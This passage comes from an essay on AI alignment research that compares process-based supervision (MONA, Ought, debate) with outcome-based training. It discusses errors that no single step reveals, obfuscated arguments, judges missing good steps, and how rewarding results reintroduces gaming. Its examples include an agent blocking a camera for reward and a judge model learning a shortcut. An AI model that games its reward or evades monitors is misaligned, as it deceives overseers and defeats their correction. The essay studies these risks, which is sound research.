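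Both models date from 2025, so the 25% probably understates what current agents can do. The comparison with a single agent is more informative, because the same model did much better when it could see both features.

A mismatch can also arise between parts that developers train separately, as they would in Ought's system of understood components. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) studied a system that infers a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. One network, the decomposer, proposes an intermediate result, and a second network writes a short piece of code to reach it. A task might be to turn [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. The reference solution subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them, so the first intermediate result is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1].

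Decomposers are usually trained with rewards for matching reference subgoals. In this example, a decomposer might propose [7, 0, 2, 3, −1], which matches the reference in three places out of five, so it gets a fairly good score. But no single operation in the system's programming language produces that list, so the second network can't do anything useful with it. An operation that changes each number separately would have to turn one of the input's 1s into 0 and the other into −1.

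Zenkner and colleagues compared this training with a method that also rewarded the decomposer when its subgoal made the correct code easier for the second network to write. On one set of list-processing tasks, the results were:

| | Trained only to match the reference | Also trained on the second network's response |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal matches the reference | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| Second network writes the correct piece of code | 73.0% | 87.2% |
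| Whole task solved | 66.5% | 73.6% |

A subgoal's local score for similarity to the reference was therefore a poor guide to whether the next component could use it. When the researchers supplied the reference subgoals directly, the system solved 94.7% of the tasks, more than with either trained decomposer, so most of the problem came from imperfect copies of the reference. But of 2,000 tasks, the new method also solved about 63 that the system failed with perfect reference subgoals, including some with longer programs. For those tasks, a valid subgoal was unsuitable for the component that had to carry it out.

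The two methods performed equally well on a third set of tasks, which involved editing text and had a fixed order of subgoals. The mismatch seems to matter when a task can be split in several ways and the next component handles some of those splits better than others. The remedy in this experiment needed feedback only from the next component, so it stayed much closer to local judging than training every part on the final result would.

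### Work that belongs to nobody

In another run that Li and colleagues describe, a main agent had to rebuild a software package called verifiers. It assigned parsers, utilities, documentation, example environments and a mock client to five sub-agents, but it didn't assign anyone the core module that defined the environments. One sub-agent later reported that it couldn't test the package from end to end because the module was missing, and the finished package passed none of the official tests. Even a judge that scored all five assignments accurately wouldn't have penalized the missing module, because none of the assignments included it.

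A single agent can leave gaps too. *LoLBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on large software systems, finds that their most common failure is incomplete knowledge of how modules relate. An agent typically changes only some of the files and modules that a new feature affects, though each change may be correct.

Li and colleagues reviewed 1,062 runs and found 804 instances of poor coordination. Only 16 involved work that nobody owned, and 5 involved a missing agreement about how parts should connect. In 213 instances, agents interfered with each other's files, and in 154, the main agent launched so many sub-agents that time ran out. Still, on the benchmark with the longest tasks, all three coding agents they studied passed a larger share of tests when they could use sub-agents, by up to 6 percentage points.

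These counts suggest that mismatches and gaps are fairly rare when a capable agent oversees the whole task. They are weaker evidence about purely local judging, because the main agent in the systems that Li and colleagues studied knew the overall goal, wrote the sub-agents' instructions and could test the combined result. A developer who relied only on local checks would lose that protection.

### People judging one step at a time

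In January 2020, two years before its essay on supervising process, Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment in which people judged arguments step by step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations from the review to support each subclaim. A different expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

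Other participants judged single steps without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others had to assume the subclaims were true and estimate how likely the main claim was to be true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements. With the pass mark that gave the best results, which Ought chose after seeing the data, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Accuracy was 65% when judges saw the main claim with quotations but no subclaims, and 55% when they saw the claim alone, about what guessing would achieve. Judging steps therefore gave some information about the whole argument, but the experiment did not establish that adding subclaims helped.

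The judges' estimates for the same step varied widely, so the results depended heavily on how Ought combined them. The judges also tended to believe what they read, and most average estimates were above 50% even for false claims. With another plausible pass mark, nine false claims passed every step, and only about 60% of the accepted claims were true.

In one example, the false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and details elsewhere in the review made this clear, such as the fact that one of them had graduated from college. If $S$ is the claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the whole text, Ought describes such cases as

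$$P(S\mid q)>0.6\quad\text{but}\quad P(S\mid q,t)<0.1$$

A judge who saw only the quotation could reason well and still approve the step. The other expert couldn't easily object, because no short quotation contained the correction.

Other errors support the objection less directly. Ought found that in eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted, the judges missed that key evidence was absent, and that eight of the nine contained steps that were too complicated. Better judges or smaller steps might have prevented some of these mistakes. The experiment was also exploratory, and Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, choosing claims that suited this form of argument.

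In late 2018, Ought ran a less formal trial in which programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes to read the previous players' notes and code, make some progress and hand over to someone new. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 puzzles and solving 4. The longest chain passed through 41 people and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes.

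The trial illustrates how a mistake can get past many competent people when none of them has time to understand the whole program. It doesn't show that splitting the work caused the poor result, because nobody measured the same people working alone, the players had no practice at dividing tasks, and many puzzles received little attention.

### Errors that no single step reveals

Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, looked for wrong answers in which every step seemed right. They had a language model write its reasoning in a strict format of named steps with stated inputs and outputs. In one task, the model judged whether a sentence about sport was plausible by naming the athlete's sport, naming the sport the action belonged to, and comparing the two.

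When a final answer was wrong, the researchers looked for the first step with a clearly incorrect output. If they found none, they called the failure a non-local error. Across 23 kinds of task, 11.7% of the model's attempts ended in a wrong answer and 2.6% contained a non-local error, so non-local errors made up about 22% of the failures. More than 80% of the non-local errors came from three tasks: closing nested brackets, recognising shapes from drawing commands and judging formal arguments.

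The most common non-local error was copying a value from the wrong place. In the sports task, for example, the model could identify both sports correctly and then compare the wrong pair of phrases. The comparison was right for its inputs, but a judge who also checked where each input came from would catch the error. Some errors are therefore non-local because the check is defined too narrowly. To catch others, a judge must know which step should come next. Non-local errors were more common in tasks where the sequence of steps varied a lot between problems (a correlation of 0.51), but they had almost no correlation with the number of steps (0.04). This suggests that deciding how to arrange the steps caused more of these errors than the length of the work did.

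A harder problem arises when a false conclusion does depend on a faulty step, but nobody can tell which one. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano found it while testing debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. One debater gives a long argument for a false answer. Both debaters know the answer is false, so the argument must contain a mistake, but neither knows where. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

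Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Quick tests prove that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can choose some number $X$ and claim both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than $X$ and that it has none larger than $X$ except itself. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one could factor the number.

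The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range into smaller intervals and claim that each contains no factor. If there are a million intervals, at most two of these claims are false, but the overall conclusion is still false. A judge who checked a thousand of them at random would have about a 0.2% chance of finding a mistake.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because an honest proof that the number isn't prime looks very different. But they could build less obvious arguments of the same kind for every physics question they studied. They chose a subclaim that would probably be true if the desired answer were right and had about an even chance of being true otherwise, then argued for it in the same way, and repeated the process. Honest arguments in these debates were also long, and a single mistake could undermine them. To favour the honest side, judges often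 had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

A developer using process supervision might respond by having the judge score every step, so that the faulty one is sure to be inspected. This works only if the argument is short enough to write out in steps that the judge can follow. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a calculation that is short when written for an AI system to check may be far too long when written for people to check. Designers of debate therefore want to inspect only a small part of the argument, but natural ways of choosing that part run into the obfuscated arguments problem.

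### When local checks are enough

Checking each step separately is enough when a computer verifies a proof. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and statements already proved by a fixed rule that never leads from true statements to a false one. If every step passes, the theorem follows from the axioms. Cohen and Cohen contrast the written reasoning of language models with such symbolic proofs, whose steps people can verify and combine in well-understood ways.

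The format of a formal proof rules out all three causes of failure. A working checker catches every slip, however long the proof. Every step uses the same precisely defined language, so a result keeps its meaning when a later step uses it. If a step is missing, some statement is left without a proof, and the checker reports the gap.

Checking every step of a formal proof guarantees only the theorem as written. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, and writes the theorem as "the program always returns a list in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because the developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Checking the proof's steps will not reveal the omission. To find it, somebody has to compare the theorem with what people want from the program.

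Inexact checks can also suffice if the final result tolerates a few errors. Barnes and Christiano note that checking steps at random can justify trust in an argument that would fail only if many of its steps were wrong. For example, a few mistakes in ten thousand records barely change an estimate of a town's average age. Computer programs and chains of deductions usually tolerate far fewer errors.

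The most striking success of working in small steps came on a task that allows no errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and made a separate request for every move.

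To prevent slips from accumulating, they had the model answer each request several times and accepted an answer once it was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p=0.99$ and a lead of four votes, the chance of completing all the moves without an error is about 99%. Without voting, the same model would have a 37% chance of completing the first hundred. In the actual run, a lead of three was enough for the system to make every move correctly, because the model's answers were usually wrong only about once in a thousand times. The researchers also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong and tended to be wrong on the same steps.

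Voting corrected the slips, but the researchers had broken the task into steps themselves. Each request contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to return its move and the new position in a fixed format, and these became the input to the next request. The researchers had settled in advance what counted as a step, how the steps fitted together and that they would lead to a solution. Voting couldn't have corrected a mistake in any of these. In the dose example, if the instructions led every copy of the model to return the weight in pounds, the copies would all agree on a figure that made the dose wrong.

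Meyerson and colleagues say their experiment tested only whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they had the insight to devise one. In early work on multiplying large numbers, models proposed ways to split the problem and voted on the proposals, with promising results. The researchers leave open whether some important problems can't be split into such small steps, or can be split only in ways that are too hard to find.

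On most agent tasks, then, somebody also has to judge how the task was split up. Ought's account of process supervision allows for this by treating the splitting as a subtask of its own. The judge of that subtask needs to see more of the task than the judges of the parts do. For the drug-dose program, the judge has to ask which unit the weight is in when it passes from one module to the other. For the verifiers package, the judge has to compare the list of assignments with everything the package has to do, and notice that nobody is writing the core module.

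## Good actions that a judge of steps fails to recognise

A judge can also mistakenly give a mediocre score to a step that the project needs. With a one-step credit horizon, later success can't correct that score. Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that this makes the loss of competence very large for very capable agents, and "potentially infinite", meaning that they might achieve nothing significant.

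Byrnes imagines one team that has to use Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision and another that can do whatever makes its AI system most powerful. He defines the loss in power from process-based supervision as how much more powerful the second team's system is. He thought this loss might be zero or even negative for the systems of 2023, which weren't very good at working things out or learning from their mistakes. His forecast of the loss, like his forecast of betrayal, concerns later, more brain-like systems and may not apply to language models. He also worried that his objections had good answers he hadn't looked hard enough to find.

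### An agent with no interest in the project

Byrnes thinks an agent with a one-step horizon is much stranger than an employee who doesn't care about the company and has to justify everything to the boss. He imagines someone who believes, whenever they write an email, that the world will end just before they press Send. They expect their boss to then inspect the email at the gates of heaven, decide whether sending it would have been right for the project, and send them to heaven or hell. The world doesn't end, but they believe the same thing about the next email. Even a lazy or corrupt employee cares a little about next week's meeting with the boss, or about the trouble a careless email could cause. Such consequences affect the agent's choices only to the extent that the judge foresees them and has an opinion about them.

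All the pressure to advance the project therefore comes from the judge. Byrnes concludes that the judge must be able to pick out the only helpful proposal from 1,000 or 1,000,000 similar-looking ones, not just confirm that a good proposal is good.

Suppose only one possible proposal is useful, and a judge always approves it but also approves 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 proposals, the judge approves the useful one and about ten useless ones. An agent that cares only about approval has no reason to prefer any of these, so it makes the useful proposal about one time in ten. With 1,000,000 proposals, it does so about one time in 10,000.

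This calculation assumes that the agent starts with no preference among the proposals. A language model starts with habits learned from human writing, and people who write to bolt suppliers usually have a reason. Its first proposals are therefore much better than random choices, and the judge mainly has to avoid pushing it towards worse ones. Byrnes's argument gets stronger as reinforcement learning replaces these habits, because a long search gives the agent more chances to find useless proposals that score slightly higher.

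### The email to the bolt supplier

Byrnes first argues that the judge lacks context. In his example, an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This might be exactly the right question, but to know that, a judge would need to understand a lot about the design so far, as well as aerospace engineering and metallurgy. The judge doesn't have this understanding, which the agent built up during the project. Byrnes expects the project to go much worse than if the judge had done the work herself, unless each audit comes close to redoing the project up to that point.

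Audits of that kind could take a great deal of work. If a project has 200 steps, the judge might audit a random 5% of them, redoing everything up to and including the audited step each time. The ten audits would average about 100 steps each, so the judge would redo about 1,000 steps to supervise a project of 200.

Rohin Shah answered a similar worry about computer-using agents by saying that the judge can see the history of the task. A judge who follows the whole project only has to learn the context once, and reading about work is usually quicker than doing it. Farquhar and colleagues add that scoring can happen offline during training, so a judge can spend much longer on a score than would be practical while an agent is working. If the agent learns general habits from these scores, developers don't have to pay for the same audits again on every project.

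How much the history helps depends on where the agent keeps its understanding. Byrnes is describing insights and intuitions that exist only in the agent's head. Most current language-model agents don't change their networks during a task, so they learn about the project from text that a judge can also read. An AI judge given the same text would have the same information, although it might draw different conclusions. The history helps much less if the agent's network changes as it works, or if the agent thinks for hours and the judge sees only the final proposal.

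Farquhar and colleagues also argue that evaluating a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out, so the judge can approve a step if she sees why it would be useful, assuming that the agent will carry on. In the aeroplane example, she would have to understand why the tempering temperature matters, but wouldn't have to think of the question or know how to redesign the wing if the answer were unwelcome. This is a good reply to the objection that she would have to redo the project. It is less convincing as a reply to the problem of the thousand similar proposals, because she still has to see why this question matters more than one about the supplier's packaging.

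Shah also replied that the judge can correct a mistake at the next step. In his example, an agent is booking a restaurant table and an inattentive judge approves a click on "Menu". When the menu opens, the judge can see that the agent should go back and click on "Book". Shah expected an agent trained this way to click on the wrong link sometimes, but not to be useless. He was discussing a fairly weak agent, and didn't say how it would compare with one trained on results.

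This works for bad steps that visibly fail, but when the agent never takes a good step, there is no visible result to correct. If the judge prefers other proposals to the email, nobody learns the tempering temperature, and the project may continue for months before a bolt cracks in a test. The judge might then see why the question was valuable, but by then the mistake would be expensive.

### The $225 laser standard

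Byrnes's second argument is about steps that are useful because they would teach the agent something. An agent working on a cheaper lidar sensor says it isn't certain how to calculate the legal intensity limit for some laser pulses, and proposes to buy the official safety standard for $225. Whether the purchase is a good idea depends on whether the agent already knows the answer. It may know and claim to be uncertain because the proposal sounds responsible. The judge can consider whether she would be uncertain herself, but the agent may have read something she hasn't, or missed something obvious to her.

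Byrnes thinks developers can at best hope for an agent that gathers the information a judge thinks the agent might need. He considers this very different from an agent that notices its own confusion and resolves it.

Suppose the standard would save $2,000 of rework if the agent doesn't know the rule, and nothing if it does. If $q$ is the judge's estimate of the chance that the agent doesn't know, buying the standard is worthwhile on average when

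$$2000\,q>225,\quad\text{or}\quad q>0.1125$$

A judge who thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent doesn't know the rule should approve buying the standard. The agent then learns to buy it whether or not it needs it, which wastes $225 when it doesn't. If the judge thinks the chance is only 5%, the agent learns not to buy the standard, and the project loses $1,775 when the agent really doesn't know the rule. When information is cheap, a judge can avoid most of the loss by approving purchases that may be unnecessary. It is much less practical to approve six-month experiments that may be unnecessary, and agents on open-ended research projects have to choose between many such experiments.

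The replies that work for the aeroplane are weaker here. The judge can see from the history what the agent has read, but not what it understood or remembers from its original training. Shah suggests that the judge of a computer-using agent should see the immediate effect of each action, but this doesn't help much either. The judge would see the downloaded standard and could check that it covers the right kind of laser, but not whether the agent needed it. MONA also lets the agent explain its proposal, but the judge can't trust the explanation in this case.

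Byrnes notes that the problem would be easier if researchers could look inside the network and see whether the agent was uncertain. Without this, a developer could still make some progress by asking the agent for the legal limit as a separate step. If the judge scores a correct answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a wrong answer, an agent with a one-step horizon has no reason to pretend it doesn't know, because it gets no credit for making a later purchase look justified. But the judge has to know the correct answer to score this step. The developer can buy a copy of a published standard for training, but nobody has the answer to an original research question yet.

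### Move 37

Byrnes's third argument is that process-based supervision rules out actions that are good for reasons no judge can follow. His example is from 2016, when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the grandmaster Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder, but after the game experts understood that it was brilliant. Byrnes thinks that slow, careful audits with help from AI systems would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

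Farquhar and colleagues largely agree. They write that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. They defend losing such moves as part of the tradeoff, since people can't reliably tell a discovery from an exploit when the reward is flawed. MONA discourages both because the judge doesn't see the point of either.

Letting the agent explain its proposals may help the judge recognise some of these actions. Experts did eventually understand move 37. AlphaGo couldn't explain its moves, but a language model can try, and a judge who understands the explanation can approve a step she would never have thought of. With the bolt supplier, the agent can include the missing context in its proposal. In both cases, the developer has to accept the risk that the agent learns to write persuasive but unsound explanations.

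An agent may also be able to do better than its judge without understanding anything that she doesn't. Farquhar, David Lindner and Shah point out that it can work at a speed and scale that people can't, which may make new strategies possible. The MONA paper also includes a mathematical result about outperforming an expert. Let $\pi$ be the expert's way of acting, and let $V_\pi(s)$ be the total reward that the expert would collect on average from situation $s$ onwards. Suppose the approval for an action is the average of $V_\pi$ over the situations it could lead to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with perfect optimisation, the resulting agent satisfies

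$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s)\ge V_\pi(s)\quad\text{for every situation } s$$

The agent can always choose the action the expert would have taken, so its choice is at least as good as hers if she were to take over afterwards. It makes the same kind of choice at each later step. The MONA agent can do better than the expert, and so better than a perfect imitator of her, whenever she can recognise a better situation than the one her own choice would have led to.

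A made-up position in a board game shows both what this result offers and where it stops:

| Move | Chance of winning if the judge plays on | Chance of winning with perfect play afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A, the judge's own choice | 50% | 55% |
| B | 55% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 90% |

If the approval for each move equals the judge's own chance of winning after it, the agent plays B and does better than the judge would have. It doesn't play C, although C is by far the best move and all the judge's estimates are correct. She wouldn't know how to follow C up, so her own chance of winning after it is low. If she assumed that the agent would play the rest of the game, she might approve of C, but only if she could see how the agent would follow it up.

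The theorem therefore shows that an agent can outperform its judge, but the agent still wouldn't choose moves like C. Nor does the theorem resolve Byrnes's argument about context, because it assumes that the approval correctly reflects how well the expert would do after every possible action. On the aeroplane project, she would have to know how well she could continue from a half-finished design whose development she hadn't followed.

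### How well people and models judge research proposals

All these replies depend on judges who can tell a useful step from one that merely sounds useful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability on proposals for AI safety research, where it is often impossible to check quickly whether an idea is good. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

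The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident after the discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion would agree with the preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. Guessing would give 50%. The uncertainty for each model is about 10 percentage points either way, so most models were indistinguishable from guessing.

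Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at carrying out tasks as agents. *TASTE* didn't compare judging proposals with writing them, so it doesn't refute the claim that judging is easier. But developers can't assume that a model that does the work well will also be good at judging what to do next.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because, unlike the researchers, they didn't get to discuss their judgements. In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, whereas a judge under MONA could spend weeks. The reader doubted that ten minutes was enough for either people or models to form a considered opinion.

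Without discussion, the researchers were not very consistent either. When two of them compared proposals written for the same question, they agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. In 17% of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. A more careful judge could avoid these mistakes. But 23% came from different expectations about things like whether a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.

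Judges can be useful for training even when their agreement is low. If one proposal in each pair is better and two judges make independent mistakes, judges who are each right 62% of the time will agree only about 53% of the time. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out over many scores. For example, a majority of 101 independent judgements, each with a 60% chance of being right, is right about 98% of the time.

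However, some of the models' mistakes weren't random. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, so it must have done badly on the 18 pairs in which they answered the same one. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but judging them is similar to the work of a step judge, who compares several possible next steps in the same situation. Training an agent on more scores from a judge with this bias would teach it to echo the question more closely.

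*TASTE* also can't measure how often experts overlook a good idea, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. It treats the confident researcher's preference as the correct answer, so a model would lose a mark for recognising the research equivalent of move 37 if the researcher had missed it.

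## How results return to the training, and gaming with them

A developer who trains an agent on a judge's approval can still see how the tasks turn out. If the judge has missed a mismatch between parts or undervalued an unusual idea, the final scores will be lower, and training on those scores is the obvious way to raise them. Critics of process supervision expect developers to do this and gaming to return as a result.

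### Why end-to-end training attracts developers

Ought made a version of this argument in its 2022 essay, although it favours process supervision. It called outcome-based optimisation an attractor, meaning a state that systems tend to move towards and then stay in. A team that sensibly divides a task into components and tracks one score for the whole system can almost always raise that score by adjusting all the components together. The components then drift from their original roles, until nobody can tell what one of them does by looking at it alone.

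The reasoning is simple. Let $\theta$ stand for all the adjustable settings in the system, $\theta_0$ for the settings that local training produced, and $M(\theta)$ for the measured score. Then

$$\max_{\theta} M(\theta)\ \ge\ M(\theta_0)$$

because $\theta_0$ is one of the options. The "almost" is needed because training may not find the better settings, or the improvement may not carry over to new tasks. The inequality also applies only to the measured score. If $M$ is a flawed proxy, the settings that maximise it can be worse than $\theta_0$ for the people who use the system.

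The program-writing system that Zenkner and colleagues studied shows a mild form of this drift. When they trained the component that proposes subgoals on how well the next component could use them, the system succeeded more often, but far fewer of the subgoals matched the reference.

Ought also noted that researchers in computer vision and language processing had replaced structured systems with end-to-end ones, which did much better on standard tests. It added that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and that their researchers preferred training on outcomes even where it worked less well. In 2022 Ought still thought process-based systems were ahead, but mainly because most of the world's software used little machine learning.

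Ought's argument that process-based systems could also sustain themselves is weaker. Suppose one part of such a system proposes changes and gives reasons for them, and it proposes altering a component's settings only because this improves overall results. The part that evaluates proposals would reject the change because the component would no longer have a role that makes sense independently of the overall objective. Ought concedes that this applies only to individual systems and assumes a fairly clear line between components that have such a role and components that don't.

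Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the essay, asked why the people maintaining a system would add this rule despite strong pressure to optimise for results. He thought reuse was a better reason to expect modular systems to survive. For example, the maker of a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or connect a general vision network to a general movement network. The second design could be much cheaper, because many products would share the cost of training the two networks. Another commenter replied that maintainers also have a commercial reason for caution, because a system optimised only for results on its training tasks may misbehave in new circumstances.

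Reuse gives companies a reason to keep components separate, but not to stop training each one on results. Ought mentions the researcher Eric Drexler's picture of AI services with clearly defined roles, each trained on outcomes. Ought also expects the pressure to train on results to weaken as process-based systems improve, so the pressure varies with how much competence developers lose by supervising process instead.

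### Rewarding the whole task

Results return to the training most directly when the developer adds a score for the finished task and the algorithm passes it back to earlier steps. In Ought's question-answering system, for example, a developer could train the search component to imitate people's queries, or reward it for queries that lead to highly rated final answers. OpenAI used the second method to train WebGPT, which answers questions by searching the web.

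Keeping the step scores alongside the final score doesn't prevent gaming, as the easy tests showed. Farquhar and colleagues warn that keeping both can even make a bad process harder to detect.

### Step scores that come from the final result

Results can also return to the training through the step scores. The training then looks like process supervision, since every step or subtask has its own score, but the scores depend on how the task ended. Several methods from 2026 work this way, and their performance shows why developers find the approach attractive.

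Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, trained language models to split a mathematics problem into at least three subproblems, solve them, and then solve the original. For each problem, the model proposes four sets of subproblems and makes eight attempts with each set. The subproblems have no known answers, so an attempt earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The same reward applies to all the work on the subproblems in that attempt. A set of subproblems earns nothing if all eight attempts with it fail and at least one attempt with another set succeeds.

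The researchers tested a model with 4 billion parameters on four sets of competition problems:

| | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training, reasoning straight through | 42.7% | 72.1% |
| After training to reason straight through | 37.5% | 69.0% |
| After training to split problems | 46.1% | 75.3% |

The paper's reported gains of 8.6 and 6.3 points are the differences between the last two rows. Ordinary training made this model worse, so the gains over the untrained model were smaller, at 3.4 and 3.2 points. Both trained versions learned from final answers, so the experiment shows the value of learning to split problems, but not how much a developer would lose by having a judge score the subproblems.

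When Liang, Li and colleagues didn't require a minimum number of subproblems, the model gradually stopped producing useful ones and went back to solving the original problem directly. The reward favoured correct answers whether or not the split was meaningful. The researchers argue that it still favours correct work on subproblems, because solving a subproblem correctly should never make a correct final answer less likely. But a subproblem may make no difference to the final answer, and the model can then answer it badly without losing any reward.

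Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, divide the reward for a whole task among named subtasks. For science experiments in a text-based world, these include finding the right objects, doing things in the right order and reasoning correctly about the results. After each attempt, the model grades itself from 1 to 5 on every subtask and names the turn that decided how that subtask went. If $R$ is the reward for the whole task and $g_k$ the grade for subtask $k$, that subtask's share is

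$$r_k=R\,\frac{g_k-1}{\sum_j (g_j-1)}$$

Suppose two attempts both score 0.4. In the first, the agent collects the right objects but misreads the results, so it gets a 4 for collecting and a 2 for reasoning, which give shares of 0.3 and 0.1. In the second, the grades and shares are reversed. Training on totals alone treats the two attempts the same. The new method compares each share with the average of 0.2 for that subtask, so it reinforces the collecting in the first attempt and the reasoning in the second. It concentrates this credit around the turns that the model identified.

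The method raised scores by 11.5 points on the science tasks and 9.8 on a grid where the agent must avoid holes, compared with training on the total alone. On two question-answering and research tasks, the difference was within the noise. Terzolo and colleagues had expected this pattern, because a single total loses more information when an agent does well on some subtasks and badly on others. The method also lets the agent retry failed attempts, which probably explains part of the gain. The researchers needed several tries to find a good list of subtasks for each task.

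The shares always add up to $R$, so the model can't increase its total reward by grading itself generously. Terzolo and colleagues intended this as a safeguard, and it is a good one against inflated grades. But it also means a perfectly executed subtask gets no reward if the attempt scores 0. If an agent reaches a high $R$ by gaming the final measure, the formula divides all of that reward among the subtasks, including any that set up the gaming.

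The gains from this kind of credit can be large. *BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares actions that serve the same function in similar situations, such as picking up whichever object the task calls for, by the rewards that followed them. It assigns credit as ordinary reinforcement learning does, but estimates it more precisely by pooling experience from many tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way succeeded on 91.5% of unfamiliar household tasks, compared with 70.1% under a standard method that gives every action in an attempt the same credit. On a shopping task, the success rates were 74.0% and 56.8%. The small model also outperformed a 7-billion-parameter model trained by the standard method.

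These studies support the claim that developers have a strong incentive to train on results. They provide much less evidence about gaming, because their comparisons measure success on the task. Developers can improve competence at little risk when the final measure is close to what people want, as with the answer to a competition problem, but using the same method on a task with a flawed final measure brings those flaws into the training.

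### A judge that learned from results

A judge can depend on results even if it never sees how the agent's current task ends. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to judge worked solutions. The model writes out its reasoning, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. It is rewarded only for the prediction. The researchers reasoned that checking the steps carefully helps a model predict the outcome, so rewarding good predictions should also improve the checking.

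In mathematics, training on just 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a test of finding the first mistake from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. On agents' tool use, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent can fail because of a missing action or a fruitless search, even when no step is clearly invalid. A judge can then predict failure without learning which steps were wrong.

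One weaker model quickly got better at predicting final correctness, but its judgements of steps peaked early and then got worse. Fan and colleagues think it learned a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions without checking the steps. A developer who tracked only prediction accuracy would have believed that the model was becoming a better judge.

The outcome labels in this experiment were sound. If a developer trained a judge on successes that included undetected gaming, the judge could learn to approve the steps that led to it. Fan and colleagues didn't test this. Such a judge would be a learned version of the judge who scores steps by predicting the measured reward.

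### Choosing agents by their final scores

Developers could also keep results out of training but use them to choose among agents or methods. A team might train fifty agents on approval of their individual steps, run them all on complete tasks, and release the one with the highest final score. Or it might compare several ways of splitting a task and keep the one that scores best. Ought counts a similar practice, searching for the neural network design with the best measured performance, as supervision of outcomes.

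It is an inference, not an experimental finding, that such choices can bring gaming back. Suppose each of the fifty agents has a 2% chance of having stumbled on a way to game the final measure, and gaming gives the highest score. The chance that the team releases an agent that games is

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 64\%$$

although no agent ever received a reward for gaming. This pressure is weaker than training on results, because choosing can only pick out gaming that has already appeared. It gets stronger if the team starts the next round of training from the winner and repeats the process.

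In the camera puzzle, an agent that blocks the camera can collect about two points, while an honest agent can collect about one. A developer who tried every credit horizon and kept the one with the highest measured reward would therefore choose a horizon at which the agent blocks the camera.

### Six ways to construct approval

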